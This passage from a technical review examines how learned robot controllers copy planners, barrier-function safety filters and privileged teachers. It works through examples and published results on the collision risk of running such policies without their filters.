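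The arm also shows the effect of poor coverage. For comparison, Clement and colleagues trained networks to imitate the optimiser's plans from the same starting states. The arm was at rest in all of those states, so the networks had no examples of planning from a moving arm, and they never reached the target without the check. The networks that trained on simulations of their own plans succeeded in 91.3% of runs.

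These tests show little about how much the networks contribute once the check is in place. A program that computed one good plan at the start and then repeated it, without a network, also succeeded in every run, and on the arm its cost was slightly lower. The network helped when the initial plan was poor, cutting the arm's extra cost from 71% to 5%. The fixed plan did well because the simulated system matched the model exactly, which a real arm would not do.

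### Collecting training data safely

Hertneck and colleagues could place their reactor in any state on a grid because they only had to solve equations. Grids quickly become impractical in larger systems, since five values for each of 13 state variables make 1.2 billion combinations. Engineers therefore usually collect examples along trajectories instead. They then have to choose whether the teacher controls the system during data collection, as in behaviour cloning, or the student does, as in DAgger.

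Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, found a compromise. During training, a model predictive controller flies a quadrotor, but it chooses actions that are close to what the student would do. At each step it minimises

expected future cost + λ × D(controller, student)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ. The controller therefore drifts towards states that the student would visit, but can refuse an action that would cause a crash. The program labels each state with the action of an ordinary controller that ignores the student. With λ = 0, the method is behaviour cloning. With a very large λ, the student in effect flies the quadrotor, as in DAgger.

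Kahn and colleagues tested PLATO in simulation, in a winding canyon at 6 metres per second and in a forest at 2 metres per second. PLATO averaged less than one crash per two-minute training round, about the same as the ordinary controller. DAgger crashed much more often once the student had most of the control. Some versions of DAgger eventually produced equally good students, but more slowly. The difference was clearest when the quadrotor moved from the canyon to the forest halfway through training. The half-trained DAgger students crashed repeatedly in the unfamiliar surroundings, while the PLATO controller departed further from its student.

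PLATO's theoretical guarantee is less convincing than these results. Like DAgger's, it limits the student's added cost to an amount proportional to episode length, provided the teacher can recover quickly from mistakes. But it also requires the divergence D to shrink as the inverse square of episode length, to about one in a million for 1,000 steps. A controller that close to the student can hardly avoid the student's dangerous actions. In practice, Kahn and colleagues raised λ only until the controller started to fly worse, which is sensible but not what the theorem assumes. The controller also avoids obstacles through a penalty rather than a strict limit, so even the training flights have no safety guarantee.

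PLATO is most useful when training has to happen on a physical machine, because DAgger's extra crashes cost nothing in a simulator.

### Copies on real machines

The speed advantage also holds on small processors. *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) describes a balancing robot with one driving wheel and one reaction wheel, which it spins to keep itself upright. Solving the control problem took several hundred milliseconds on a desktop computer, whereas a network trained on 3.5 million solved examples took less than 0.3 ms on the robot's own processor. A person could steer the robot from a keyboard. These results show that the copy is fast and works, but not how often it would fail.

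*Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows how to avoid the retraining normally needed when the model changes, such as when a robot carries a heavier load. Its network can adapt to changed parameters, so an automatic search can tune the controller on the machine. In simulation, one such network stabilised 100 randomly varied systems without retraining.

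*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) tests a certified copy of a steering controller on a physical vehicle. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) combines hardware experiments with a statistical test of 35,000 simulated runs, in which its network succeeded 97.99% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound of 97.1% on the success rate, with 99% confidence, so the network would not meet the 99% standard that Hertneck and colleagues set for their reactor.

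## Training with a barrier filter and running without it

The networks in the previous section mostly copied a finished controller. A policy can also learn its task by reinforcement learning while a safety filter corrects its unsafe actions, which prevents crashes during training. Engineers may then want to run the policy without the filter. Much of the research on this step uses filters built on a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative inside a safe set.

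### How the filter corrects an action

For a robot near a wall, the barrier function h could be the distance to the wall minus a safety margin. The filter has to keep h from falling below zero. It could forbid every action that lowers h, but then the robot could never move closer to the wall, and Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, consider that too restrictive. The usual rule limits how fast h may fall:

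rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The designer chooses α, a positive number called the gain. With a gain of 2 per second and h = 0.4 m, the robot may approach the wall at up to 0.8 m/s. At h = 0.1 m the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at h = 0 the robot must not move any closer. If h starts at zero or above and the robot always obeys the rule, h never becomes negative.

When the policy proposes an action, the filter searches for the closest action that obeys the rule:

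minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to a · u ≥ b

If the action u is the robot's velocity, a is the direction in which h rises fastest and b is −αh. Suppose h is 0.4 m and the policy proposes to move at 1.5 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.8 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. A simple formula gives the filtered action when there is one constraint, but with several the filter has to solve a quadratic program (a squared objective with linear constraints), which standard solvers do quickly.

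The designer of the filter must find a function h for which a permitted action always exists, which Guerrier and colleagues point out is difficult for some applications. With h, the filter can use a dynamics model and the current state without simulating the future, so the results in this section carry over to simulators only by analogy. A shield that simulates a backup policy also replaces unsafe actions and keeps dangerous states out of the training data, so removing it can cause the same problems. The theorems below do not apply to such a shield, because they require a measure of how far an action breaks a constraint, and the shield only accepts or rejects actions.

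### Why deleting the filter fails

In the example above, proposals of 0.9, 1.5 and 2 m/s towards the wall all become 0.8 m/s, so the robot moves the same way and earns the same reward each time. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

Aliasing matters because many algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the future reward after each action, and then adjust the policy towards actions with higher predicted reward. Markgraf and colleagues prove that an accurate critic gives all aliased proposals the same value, so these adjustments don't move the policy from 2 m/s towards 0.9 m/s. In an illustration with a simulated quadrotor, the policy's proposal was still outside the safe set after 50 updates. The critic's values are correct as long as the filter is present. Without it, the critic still gives a proposal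 of 2 m/s the value of a safe approach at 0.8 m/s, but the robot hits the wall.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, had already shown that such corrections generally disrupt Q-learning, a method that learns a value for every action, and proposed a remedy aimed at learning well with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can reach the best safe performance if the same filter stays on at run time, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same filter in training and at run time as critical to its method. Neither of these last two papers covers a policy that runs without the filter.

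The filter also prevents near-collisions, so the policy has no experience of them when it later runs alone. Behaviour cloning suffers from the same distribution shift because a skilled teacher keeps difficult states out of the data.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy may come to depend on its filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured this dependence in a study of 880 trained agents, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. The table shows their results for a runtime check that simulates a backup controller, so the results are direct evidence about simulator-based checks.

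| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with the check | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the docking tasks, a spacecraft has to get within 20 metres of another at no more than 0.2 m/s. Each row averages ten agents trained with different random seeds, and in the rows with a large drop, only some of the ten had become dependent on the filter. Penalizing interventions removed the dependence in the three-dimensional task but not in the two-dimensional one.

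Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents without a filter, using only a penalty for actual violations. These agents were consistently among the best when they ran without one. If training happens in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, engineers should probably try this first. A filter during training is much more valuable when the policy has to learn on a physical machine.

### Penalising corrections

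Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combined a barrier filter with a penalty during training. The filter corrects every unsafe proposal, and the policy then receives this addition to its reward:

min(a · u_proposed − b, 0) + exp(−‖u_proposed − u_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

The first term is the amount by which the proposal breaks the constraint. The rest becomes more negative as the correction grows but never goes below −1. In the navigation task, σ is 0.5 and the training program multiplies the total by 100. For the robot 0.4 m from its safety margin, a proposal of 0.9 m/s towards the wall incurs a penalty of about 14 points and a proposal of 1.5 m/s incurs about 156, although the filter turns both into 0.8 m/s. The penalty therefore restores the difference that aliasing had removed. It is large compared with the reward for moving towards the goal, which is at most 20 points per step.

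Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of training on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They measured success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | With the filter at run time | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

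The policy trained with only the filter did worse when run without it than the policy that never had a filter. Adding the penalty raised its success rate from 38.7% to 92.7%. But the penalty alone had a success rate only 0.8 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The combination had a clearer advantage when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, succeeding 91.7% of the time against 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training and made learning faster.

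Even the best policy failed in 7.3% of environments without the filter, compared with 1.0% with it. Yang and colleagues say such policies have internalised the safety constraints, which seems too strong when removing the filter makes failure about seven times as frequent.

They also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it without a filter. In the obstacle task, the barrier function was the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, both treated as circles. The real robot located obstacles with a depth camera and steered around them even when its operator commanded it to collide with them. On stairs, the barrier function was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot could not see the stairs and relied on sensing its own joints and movement. It climbed steps 30 cm high, while a robot running a policy trained without the barrier terms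 caught its feet and stumbled.

These demonstrations show that the method works on a complicated machine, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many attempts the robot made or how many failed. Their theorem concerns a simplified system that takes safe actions in short time steps, and does not show that the trained policy will choose such actions by itself.

### Asking the filter about near-collisions

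A penalty discourages unsafe proposals in the states the policy visits, but it does not add the missing near-collision states. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) generates those states artificially and trains the policy on the filter's outputs.

In the task, a team of robots, called agents, must reach separate goals without hitting each other, the walls or circular obstacles. During training, one central filter corrects all their actions together. It needs a constraint for every pair of agents, so a team of 3 has 3 pair constraints and a team of 20 has 190. It also needs every agent's position and proposed action. The deployed policy runs separately on each agent, without a filter or communication.

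The reinforcement learning part of training uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which evaluates only actions that appear in the data. The data contains the corrected actions, so the critic never evaluates an unsafe proposal. The policy learns to imitate the corrected actions, with more weight on those that led to higher rewards than expected and on those that the filter changed.

The other part is the distillation. At every update, the program creates 256 states as follows:

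- 40% place agents within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or another agent, and heading towards it;
- 30% are states from the training data;
- 30% are states from the training data with the agents' positions randomly shifted.

In each state, a simple controller outputs an action that moves toward the goal, with some sideways movement around obstacles. The filter corrects this action, and the policy trains to reproduce the corrected version. As in DAgger, the teacher labels states it did not visit. But here the program chooses those states, so the unfiltered policy never has to act during training, and training can continue without collisions.

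### From copying error to distance

Gadipudi and colleagues prove a chain of bounds that connects the distillation loss to the distance between agents and obstacles. Let e be the distance between the policy's action and the filter's label in some state. Let ν, the residual, be the amount by which the policy's action breaks a constraint. If the label itself satisfies the constraint, then

ν ≤ ‖a‖ e

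because changing an action by e can change a · u by at most ‖a‖ e. The factor ‖a‖ is 1 for an obstacle or wall and √2 for a pair of agents. Training reduces the average of e², so it also reduces a limit on the average of ν² over the distillation states.

The next bound applies to agents that can change their velocity instantly, known as single integrators. For a time step Δt,

hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − αΔt) hₜ − Δt νₜ

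This is exact for discrete steps because an agent that moves in a straight line never ends up closer to a circular obstacle than the linear formula predicts. If an agent starts in the safe set and ν never exceeds some value, h never falls below minus that value divided by α, however long the episode lasts. The barrier function already includes a safety margin ρ, so a collision requires h to fall below −ρ. No collision can happen as long as, at every step,

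ν < αρ

Suppose the gain is 2 per second and the margin is 0.05 m. The policy may then break the constraint by up to 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m/s. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a residual of 0.1 m/s can push the agent 5 mm further into the margin at each step, while the factor 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9 removes a tenth of the existing intrusion. These two effects cancel when the agent is 50 mm inside the margin. At that depth, the constraint requires the agent to retreat at 0.1 m/s, so it stands still if the policy falls short by 0.1 m/s.

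Larger residuals are safe if they are brief. A residual of 0.5 m/s uses up at most 47.5 mm in two steps from the edge of the margin, but a third such step could cause a collision.

The copying errors do not build up here because the barrier rule requires the agent to move back. Simchowitz and colleagues' examples, in which errors grow exponentially, have no such correction in the training data. In the earlier paper *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (2022), Cosner, Yue and Ames treated the learning error as a disturbance to prove a related guarantee for students that imitate a robust barrier-based controller. They demonstrated it in simulation on an inverted pendulum and a car, both controlled from camera images.

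### From distance to probability

A low average loss does not ensure that ν stays below αρ at every step, because the policy could make large errors in rare states. It could also visit states that the distillation program seldom generates. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore add a coverage assumption: at any step of deployment, no set of states is more than C times as likely as it is in the distillation data. Under this assumption, for each constraint and each step,

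P(collision) ≤ C × average of ν² / (αρ)²

For the gain and margin in the example, with C = 1 and a root-mean-square residual of 0.01 m/s, the bound is (0.01 / 0.1)², or 1% per step.

The proof bounds a whole episode by adding the bounds for all its steps. After 1,000 steps the total is 1,000%, and a bound above 100% gives no information. A 1% bound for the episode would require a root-mean-square residual of about 0.0003 m/s, and would still cover only one constraint. An environment with three agents and four obstacles has 27 constraints, including those for the walls, and their bounds also have to be added.

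The paper's measurements lead to the same problem. The filter for single integrators has a gain of 3 and an obstacle margin of 0.075 m, which gives a tolerance of 0.225 m/s. For policies trained with five agents and four obstacles, the root-mean-square residual on the distillation states was about 0.05 m/s, and the measured C for obstacles was at most 0.83. The bound is therefore roughly 4% per step for each obstacle constraint, and it passes 100% after 25 steps. In tests, these policies collided in 0.7% of episodes. With these numbers, the training loss does not certify the policy's safety for an episode of any useful length, although Gadipudi and colleagues write that it certifies safety.

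The coverage assumption is also difficult to check in advance because engineers can choose the distillation states, but the deployed states depend on what the policy does. Gadipudi and colleagues estimated C by running their policies without a filter in simulation, where they could already count the collisions directly. When they moved to teams of sixteen agents, the root-mean-square residual on the deployed states rose from 0.05 to 0.17 m/s and the collision rate rose from 0.7% to 16.3%. The distillation loss, measured on the original scenes, did not change.

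The theory is more useful as a guide to training. Across 21 single-integrator policies, the rank correlation between distillation loss and collision rate was 0.86. Gadipudi and colleagues checked the inequalities on tens of millions of recorded values from 75 policies and found no exceptions. Since the inequalities are proven, this mainly confirms that the program implements them correctly.

### Agents with momentum

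Real drones cannot change their velocity instantly, so Gadipudi and colleagues also study double integrators, whose action is an acceleration. The filter for these agents has to limit their speed early enough for them to brake. In some states, such as when an agent is moving too fast towards an obstacle, no available acceleration satisfies the constraint. The filter then returns the action that violates the constraint least, so the policy learns from an unsafe label.

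Gadipudi and colleagues prove a similar bound for double integrators, with an extra term for movement between decisions. In simulated approaches designed to be difficult, this movement alone used up 0.08 to 0.10 m of a 0.10 m margin. That leaves almost no room for copying errors, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee with steps of 0.05 seconds. They acknowledge that they measured the safety of these agents but did not prove it. They also do not claim a proof for the filtered training, although they recorded no collisions in any training run.

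### Collision rates without the filter

Gadipudi and colleagues tested policies that sense only nearby agents and obstacles in six settings: both kinds of dynamics, each with one agent and four obstacles, three agents and two obstacles, and three agents and four obstacles. None of the 1,800 episodes without a filter contained a collision. With 300 episodes per setting, the collision rate in each setting is below 1% with 95% confidence. Those 300 episodes were divided among three separately trained policies, so the upper bound for any single policy, based on 100 episodes, is about 3%.

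They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using double integrators in the hardest setting. In one comparison, they replaced IQL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy towards the actions with the highest critic values, including actions that were never taken.

| Training | Collisions, 3 agents | Goals reached, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents | Goals reached, 16 agents |
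|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC only | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| IQL only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| IQL and distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

The collision columns give the share of episodes with any collision, and an agent can collide and still reach its goal. The SAC result is consistent with action aliasing. The policy learned to head for its goal but did not need to learn to slow down, because the filter always did that for it. Learning only from executed actions reduced the collision rate to 8.0%, but those policies still collided in every episode with sixteen agents. Distillation made the largest difference, and it was enough by itself on the original scenes.

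The policies had trained with three agents, so the sixteen-agent episodes were far more crowded than anything they had learned from. Training for reward made the policies better at reaching goals in these episodes but less safe. Giving distillation more weight in training reduced the collisions. The policies collided in 36% of the sixteen-agent episodes at a weight of 10 and in 1.3% at a weight of 100. On the original scenes, the collision rate was zero at every weight tried, so testing only on those scenes would not have shown that some policies were much safer than others.

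In these episodes, all the agents had to cross the middle of the arena. Episodes with random starting points and goals were easier. In those, the agents had no collisions in groups of up to eight, and they collided in less than 1% of episodes with up to sixteen agents and in 3.3% with twenty.

Policies that received the positions of all agents and obstacles did worse in the hardest setting, colliding in 7.3% of episodes with single integrators and 8.3% with double integrators. They cut through narrow gaps between obstacles, while the policies with local sensing waited and reached slightly fewer goals. The network and its inputs seem to explain the difference in collisions better than the limited sensing range does, although Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer. The two kinds of policy had different network designs, and the local network received distances and directions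 in the same form the filter uses. When the researchers gave this network an unlimited sensing range, it again had no collisions on the original scenes.

Gadipudi and colleagues also trained policies with the CBF-RL method. With a single agent, CBF-RL did nearly as well as distillation, but with several double integrators, between 23% and 67% of episodes contained a collision. The comparison may be unfair to CBF-RL, because they used SAC instead of the original learning algorithm and chose the size of the penalty from three values with one random seed. With three agents and four obstacles, the policies reached at most 13% of their goals even with the filter on, so they had failed to learn the task before the filter was removed.

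Removing the filter also saves time. For twenty agents, the central filter took 16.9 ms per decision, while each agent's policy took 0.6 ms at any team size. The filter would still have fitted into the 50 ms control period, so for a team of this size the greater benefit is probably that no central computer has to collect every agent's state and proposed action before any agent can move.

### Flights with small drones

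Gadipudi and colleagues then flew the double-integrator policies on three and five Crazyflie quadrotors, whose propellers touch when the drones' centres are 13 cm apart. In 17 of 18 flights, all the drones reached their goals without contact. In the other flight, two drones met in the central opening of a tight row of obstacles, and the policy steered them towards each other until they touched. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the contact to the policy because the drones had followed its commands accurately.

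With one contact in 18 flights, the true contact rate could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence, if the flights were independent and alike. The flights were also easier than the simulation in some respects. The drones moved through a scaled-down arena at reduced speed, with a new decision every 0.1 seconds. Three flights used virtual obstacles. The physical obstacles were stacks of buckets with a radius of 16 cm, but the policy received a radius of 30 cm. In four flights, a drone's safety disc overlapped one of these enlarged obstacles, which the simulator would have counted as a collision. The extra size kept the propellers at least 3 cm from the buckets.

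The setup also kept a small part of the simulator, the dynamics model, to carry out the policy's actions. A motion-capture system measured each drone's position, and a laptop ran the policy. The laptop then used the dynamics equations from training to calculate where the chosen acceleration should take the drone next, and the drone's own controller flew it to that point. The policy chose its actions without a simulator, and the calculation that followed covered a single step and did not check for collisions.

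## Teachers that see what the student cannot

A planner or runtime check that uses a simulator can use the exact position and velocity of every object, including objects that the robot's cameras cannot see. The Atari planner had access to the game's internal state, and the central filter for robot teams had every robot's position, while each student sensed only its neighbours. Researchers call this extra information privileged. If a teacher's decisions depend on it, the student may fail no matter how many recordings it learns from.

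### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a parked van and can brake at 5 m/s². Half the time, a pedestrian behind the van is about to step into the road. The car's camera cannot show the pedestrian until the car is 4 m from the crossing point. The teacher reads the pedestrian's position from the simulator. If someone is there, it brakes fully from 10 m before the crossing point and stops just in time. Otherwise it keeps driving at 10 m/s.

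At the 10 m mark, the student has to choose how hard to brake until it can see past the van. Its image is the same whether or not a pedestrian is there, but half of its training examples are labeled "brake fully" and the other half "don't brake".

A student that learns a probability for each action will brake half the time. It hits a pedestrian at 25% of such vans, because half of them hide someone and it fails to brake for half of those. A student that learns a braking force by squared error will always brake half as hard. When a van hides someone, it reaches the 4 m mark at 8.4 m/s, sees the pedestrian, brakes fully and still hits them at 5.5 m/s. It therefore hits a pedestrian at 50% of the vans.

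The safe policy for a driver with this camera is to slow down at every van. At 6 m/s the car can stop in 3.6 m, so it only has to start braking 10.4 m away, slightly earlier than the teacher does, and pass the van at 6 m/s. But the teacher never does this, so no recording contains it.

DAgger does not help either. If the student approaches slowly and nobody is behind the van, the teacher's label tells it to speed up.

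As with other rare dangers, a student can have a low copying error and still fail in this way. If one van in 100 has a pedestrian hidden behind it, a student that always takes its most probable action agrees with the teacher at 99% of vans but hits every hidden pedestrian.

### The student learns an average

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between such a teacher and its student the imitation gap. Let f(s) be what the student observes in state s. They prove that if the student can represent every policy based on its observations, perfect training gives

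π_student(o) = average of π_teacher(s) over the training states s with f(s) = o

The average can be a poor policy even when every teacher action in it is ideal. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, while the student can only see nearby squares. The student's best strategy is to pick a direction and turn back if it sees the wrong end. The cloned student instead steps left or right at random until it can see an end. If each end is 10 squares away and the student can see one square, the best strategy takes 19 steps on average, and the cloned student takes 91.

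In experiments on a two-dimensional version, students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher could see as far as they could. They did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther.

The gap disappears if the teacher's action depends only on what the student can observe. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give this as a sufficient condition and note that the training loss otherwise has a minimum above zero. In the van example, a student that learns probabilities has a minimum loss of log 2 (about 0.69) per van. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same averaging for language models whose teacher has context that the student lacks.

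Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measure how much the hidden information matters. Their measure uses the student's belief, meaning the probability of each possible state given everything the student has observed and done so far. The decodability error εₜ at step t is 1 minus the probability of the most likely state, averaged over episodes. For a student that draws a state from its belief and takes the teacher's action for that state, they prove

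difference between student and teacher ≤ 2 Σₜ εₜ

The difference is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, so the bound also limits the added risk of a violation. At the van, the belief is split evenly and ε is 0.5, so a single such step in every episode raises the bound to 1, making it uninformative. If the student were 99% sure of the state at each of 10 uncertain steps, and certain at all others, the added risk would be at most 20%. These figures assume the student computes its belief perfectly. A second term in the bound covers errors in the belief.

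Random dynamics make the problem worse because they keep creating new uncertainty, even though the student can combine evidence from many images when the dynamics are deterministic. Song and colleagues found that, on three simulated walking tasks, distillation became less competitive with reinforcement learning as they increased the motor noise.

### Learning by Cheating

Privileged teachers can still be very useful when the student's sensors show most of what matters. The best-known example in driving is *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). Its teacher received a map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around the car in the CARLA driving simulator, and learned to drive from about four hours of recordings of a hand-written autopilot. The student then learned from the teacher, but received only the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed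 and a command such as "turn left".

Splitting the training this way separates learning to drive from learning to see, but the split did not help by itself. On one navigation task in an unfamiliar town, a student that copied the autopilot directly reached 20% of its destinations, and a student that copied the privileged teacher's driving reached 16%. Training the second student with DAgger raised its success rate to 64%. Labelling every image with the teacher's output for all four commands raised it to 96% without DAgger, and combining the two methods raised it to 100%. So the teacher helped mainly because it could label any state for any command, which recordings of the autopilot don't provide.

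The benchmark behind the 100% figure did not count collisions as failures, so the figure does not show that the student drives safely. A harder benchmark, run on a newer version of CARLA, did count them. In dense traffic and weather familiar from training, the student succeeded on 51% of routes and the privileged teacher on 46%, a difference within the reported variation. On empty roads in unfamiliar weather, the student completed 70% of routes, while the teacher completed them all. There was no traffic that could be hidden from the student, so its failures there came from failing to interpret the images. Chen and colleagues did not measure what happens when a vehicle hides a pedestrian.

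### Equal success, different collision rates

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) compares two kinds of student that learned from the same privileged expert. An agent in a simulated city has to reach a destination along foot paths and crossings, among pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles. The expert plans its route using the simulator's state, including each pedestrian's velocity. The students are versions of a small vision-language model and receive only camera images and text about their position and route. Both the expert and the students have to wait three seconds for each decision while the city keeps moving.

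The behaviour cloning student learned from 105 expert episodes. The offline reinforcement learning student also learned from recorded episodes, but it estimated each action's future reward, including penalties for collisions. Xu and colleagues first trained it on the expert's episodes, then ran it to collect 120 more and trained a new version on both sets.

| Student | Reached the destination | Collisions per 100 m | Progress per decision |
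|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, most probable action | 34.4% | 13.3 | 0.90 m |
| Cloning, random draw from its probabilities | 87.5% | 6.7 | 2.08 m |
| Reinforcement learning, expert's episodes | 78.1% | 3.7 | 3.25 m |
| Reinforcement learning, expert's and own episodes | 87.5% | 2.0 | 2.94 m |

The better cloning student and the final reinforcement learning student both reached 87.5% of their destinations, but the cloning student had 3.4 times as many collisions per 100 m. The success rate alone would not show this difference, because bumping into a pedestrian does not end an episode.

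No experiment in the paper isolates how much the expert's hidden information contributed to the difference. The student in the table's third row learned from the same expert episodes as the clones, so the change from 6.7 to 3.7 comes from the new training objective and a different way of choosing actions. Adding the student's own episodes accounts for the change from 3.7 to 2.0. Xu and colleagues suggest that those episodes showed the student situations that the expert rarely visited. This problem, called distribution shift, could occur even if the expert and student had the same information. The final student also moved further per decision, so it spent less time standing still while pedestrians walked into it. At each decision, the students received several recent images, from which they could have estimated much of the pedestrians' velocity.

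The cloned policy's behavior at crossings with signals does look like averaging. It gave almost equal probability to waiting and moving, with a slight preference for waiting. When it always took the more probable action, it sometimes waited forever. Drawing the action at random got it across, but choosing this way is unsafe near traffic. Hidden information could produce such a split, but so could poor recognition of the signals. Training a clone on an expert that lacks the privileged information would help distinguish between these explanations.

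Each row also covers only 32 episodes (16 tasks with two random seeds each), all in the easiest of the benchmark's three traffic settings.

### Giving the student a memory

If the camera showed a pedestrian walking behind the van two seconds ago, a student that remembers this can brake for the right van. Engineers can give the student several recent images or a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) combines a recurrent network with a plan calculated from the initial scene. The plan stays fixed while the robot works, so the simulator provides information before the task but not before each action.

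Longer histories are harder to learn from, and some tasks need a very long memory. Memory also cannot help if the pedestrian was behind the van before the car turned into the street. The student might then need to move for a better view, but a teacher that already has the pedestrian's position never demonstrates this. Mammadov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid in which the student sees only the three squares in front of it and has to turn to see the others, while the teacher sees every neighbouring square and never needs to turn.

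### Restricting the teacher

Engineers can also remove the gap by taking the extra information away from the teacher, but the result can be more dangerous. If the van's teacher ignores pedestrians that the camera cannot see, it drives past every van at full speed. The student can copy it perfectly and will hit someone at 50% of vans, twice as many as the student that braked at random. To avoid this, the teacher also has to allow for what it no longer sees.

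Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, modified a rule-based driving expert for CARLA so that it ignored road users outside the student's camera view. The expert also braked near visible hazards without relying on exact predictions of their movement, drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and left more room for oncoming cars when turning. With the same student network and the same amount of data, the student's driving score on a set of long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. This score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions. The expert's own score stayed at 73, although it completed 93% of the routes' length instead of 100%.

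The experiment does not separate the effect of the restricted view from that of the extra caution. Nguyen and colleagues had to write the rules specifically for driving, and they say it is an open question whether the approach works for learned experts.

RAIL avoids hand-written restrictions by training two encoder networks, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's, to produce similar codes for the same state. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning from its code alone. Its rewards must not change the encoders, because the encoders would then learn to pass on useful information that the student cannot obtain. At run time, the same policy acts on the student's code. If the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is large enough, such a teacher has an incentive to learn to slow down at vans. The drawbacks are that the teacher has to learn its task with less information and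 that training needs paired observations from both sets of sensors.

### Learning from reward after cloning

A cloned student can continue training with reinforcement learning in the simulator, where it may learn to slow down after hitting enough pedestrians. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that this usually brings back the difficulties of reinforcement learning that imitation was meant to avoid.

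Cloning can even be a bad starting point. Weihs and colleagues describe a room where one door opens with an unknown code and gives a reward of 1. The other doors are unlocked. One of them gives 2 and the rest give −2, but only the teacher knows which is which. The cloned student therefore opens an unlocked door at random. To improve, it has to unlearn this behavior and find the code by trial and error, which is practically impossible if the code is long.

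Their method, ADVISOR, imitates only where imitation can work. A second output of the network tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. If its prediction is at distance D from the teacher's choice, imitation gets the weight

w = exp(−αD)

and reward gets the weight 1 − w, where α is a positive constant. In the room with the doors, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1, while ordinary combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning averaged −0.17. At the van, the prediction would stay near 50%, so the student would learn mostly from reward there and from the teacher elsewhere.

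The resulting policy no longer copies the teacher in the states where it learned from reward. Even if the teacher was a shield with a safety proof, the student's behaviour at the van depends on how the engineers weighed a collision against a delay in the reward.

### Planning for what might be there

A simulator-based teacher can also produce cautious labels directly. For each of the student's images, it could simulate the street both with and without a pedestrian behind the van, and approve only actions that are safe in both cases. The label would depend only on what the student can see, so it would be "slow down" at every van. But someone has to decide which hidden dangers are possible, and a teacher that allows for a pedestrian behind every object may approve almost no movement.

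As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use a softer form of caution for a different kind of uncertainty. They run several simulators with different physical properties and compare the next states that these predict. During training, the policy pays the cost

c(s, a) + λ × (variance of the predicted next states)

so it learns to avoid actions whose results are hard to predict. The trained policy runs without the simulators. As and colleagues prove that it keeps its expected total cost within the limit on the real system, provided that the penalty is large enough to cover the mismatch between the simulators and reality. Nobody knows that mismatch exactly, so engineers have to choose λ by judgement and testing, and too large a value makes the policy avoid states that are in fact safe.

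The method worked on two real robots, but in its current form it would not slow the car at the van. All of its simulators would predict the same clear road unless they also differed in whether someone is standing behind the van.

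## Testing and proving the safety of the copy

Hertneck and colleagues used simulated test runs to argue that the student for their reactor was itself safe, and Gadipudi and colleagues used the training loss to argue the same for their robots. Engineers can also prove that the student is safe, certify the data it learns from, or test it on recordings from the real system.

### Distilling into a decision tree

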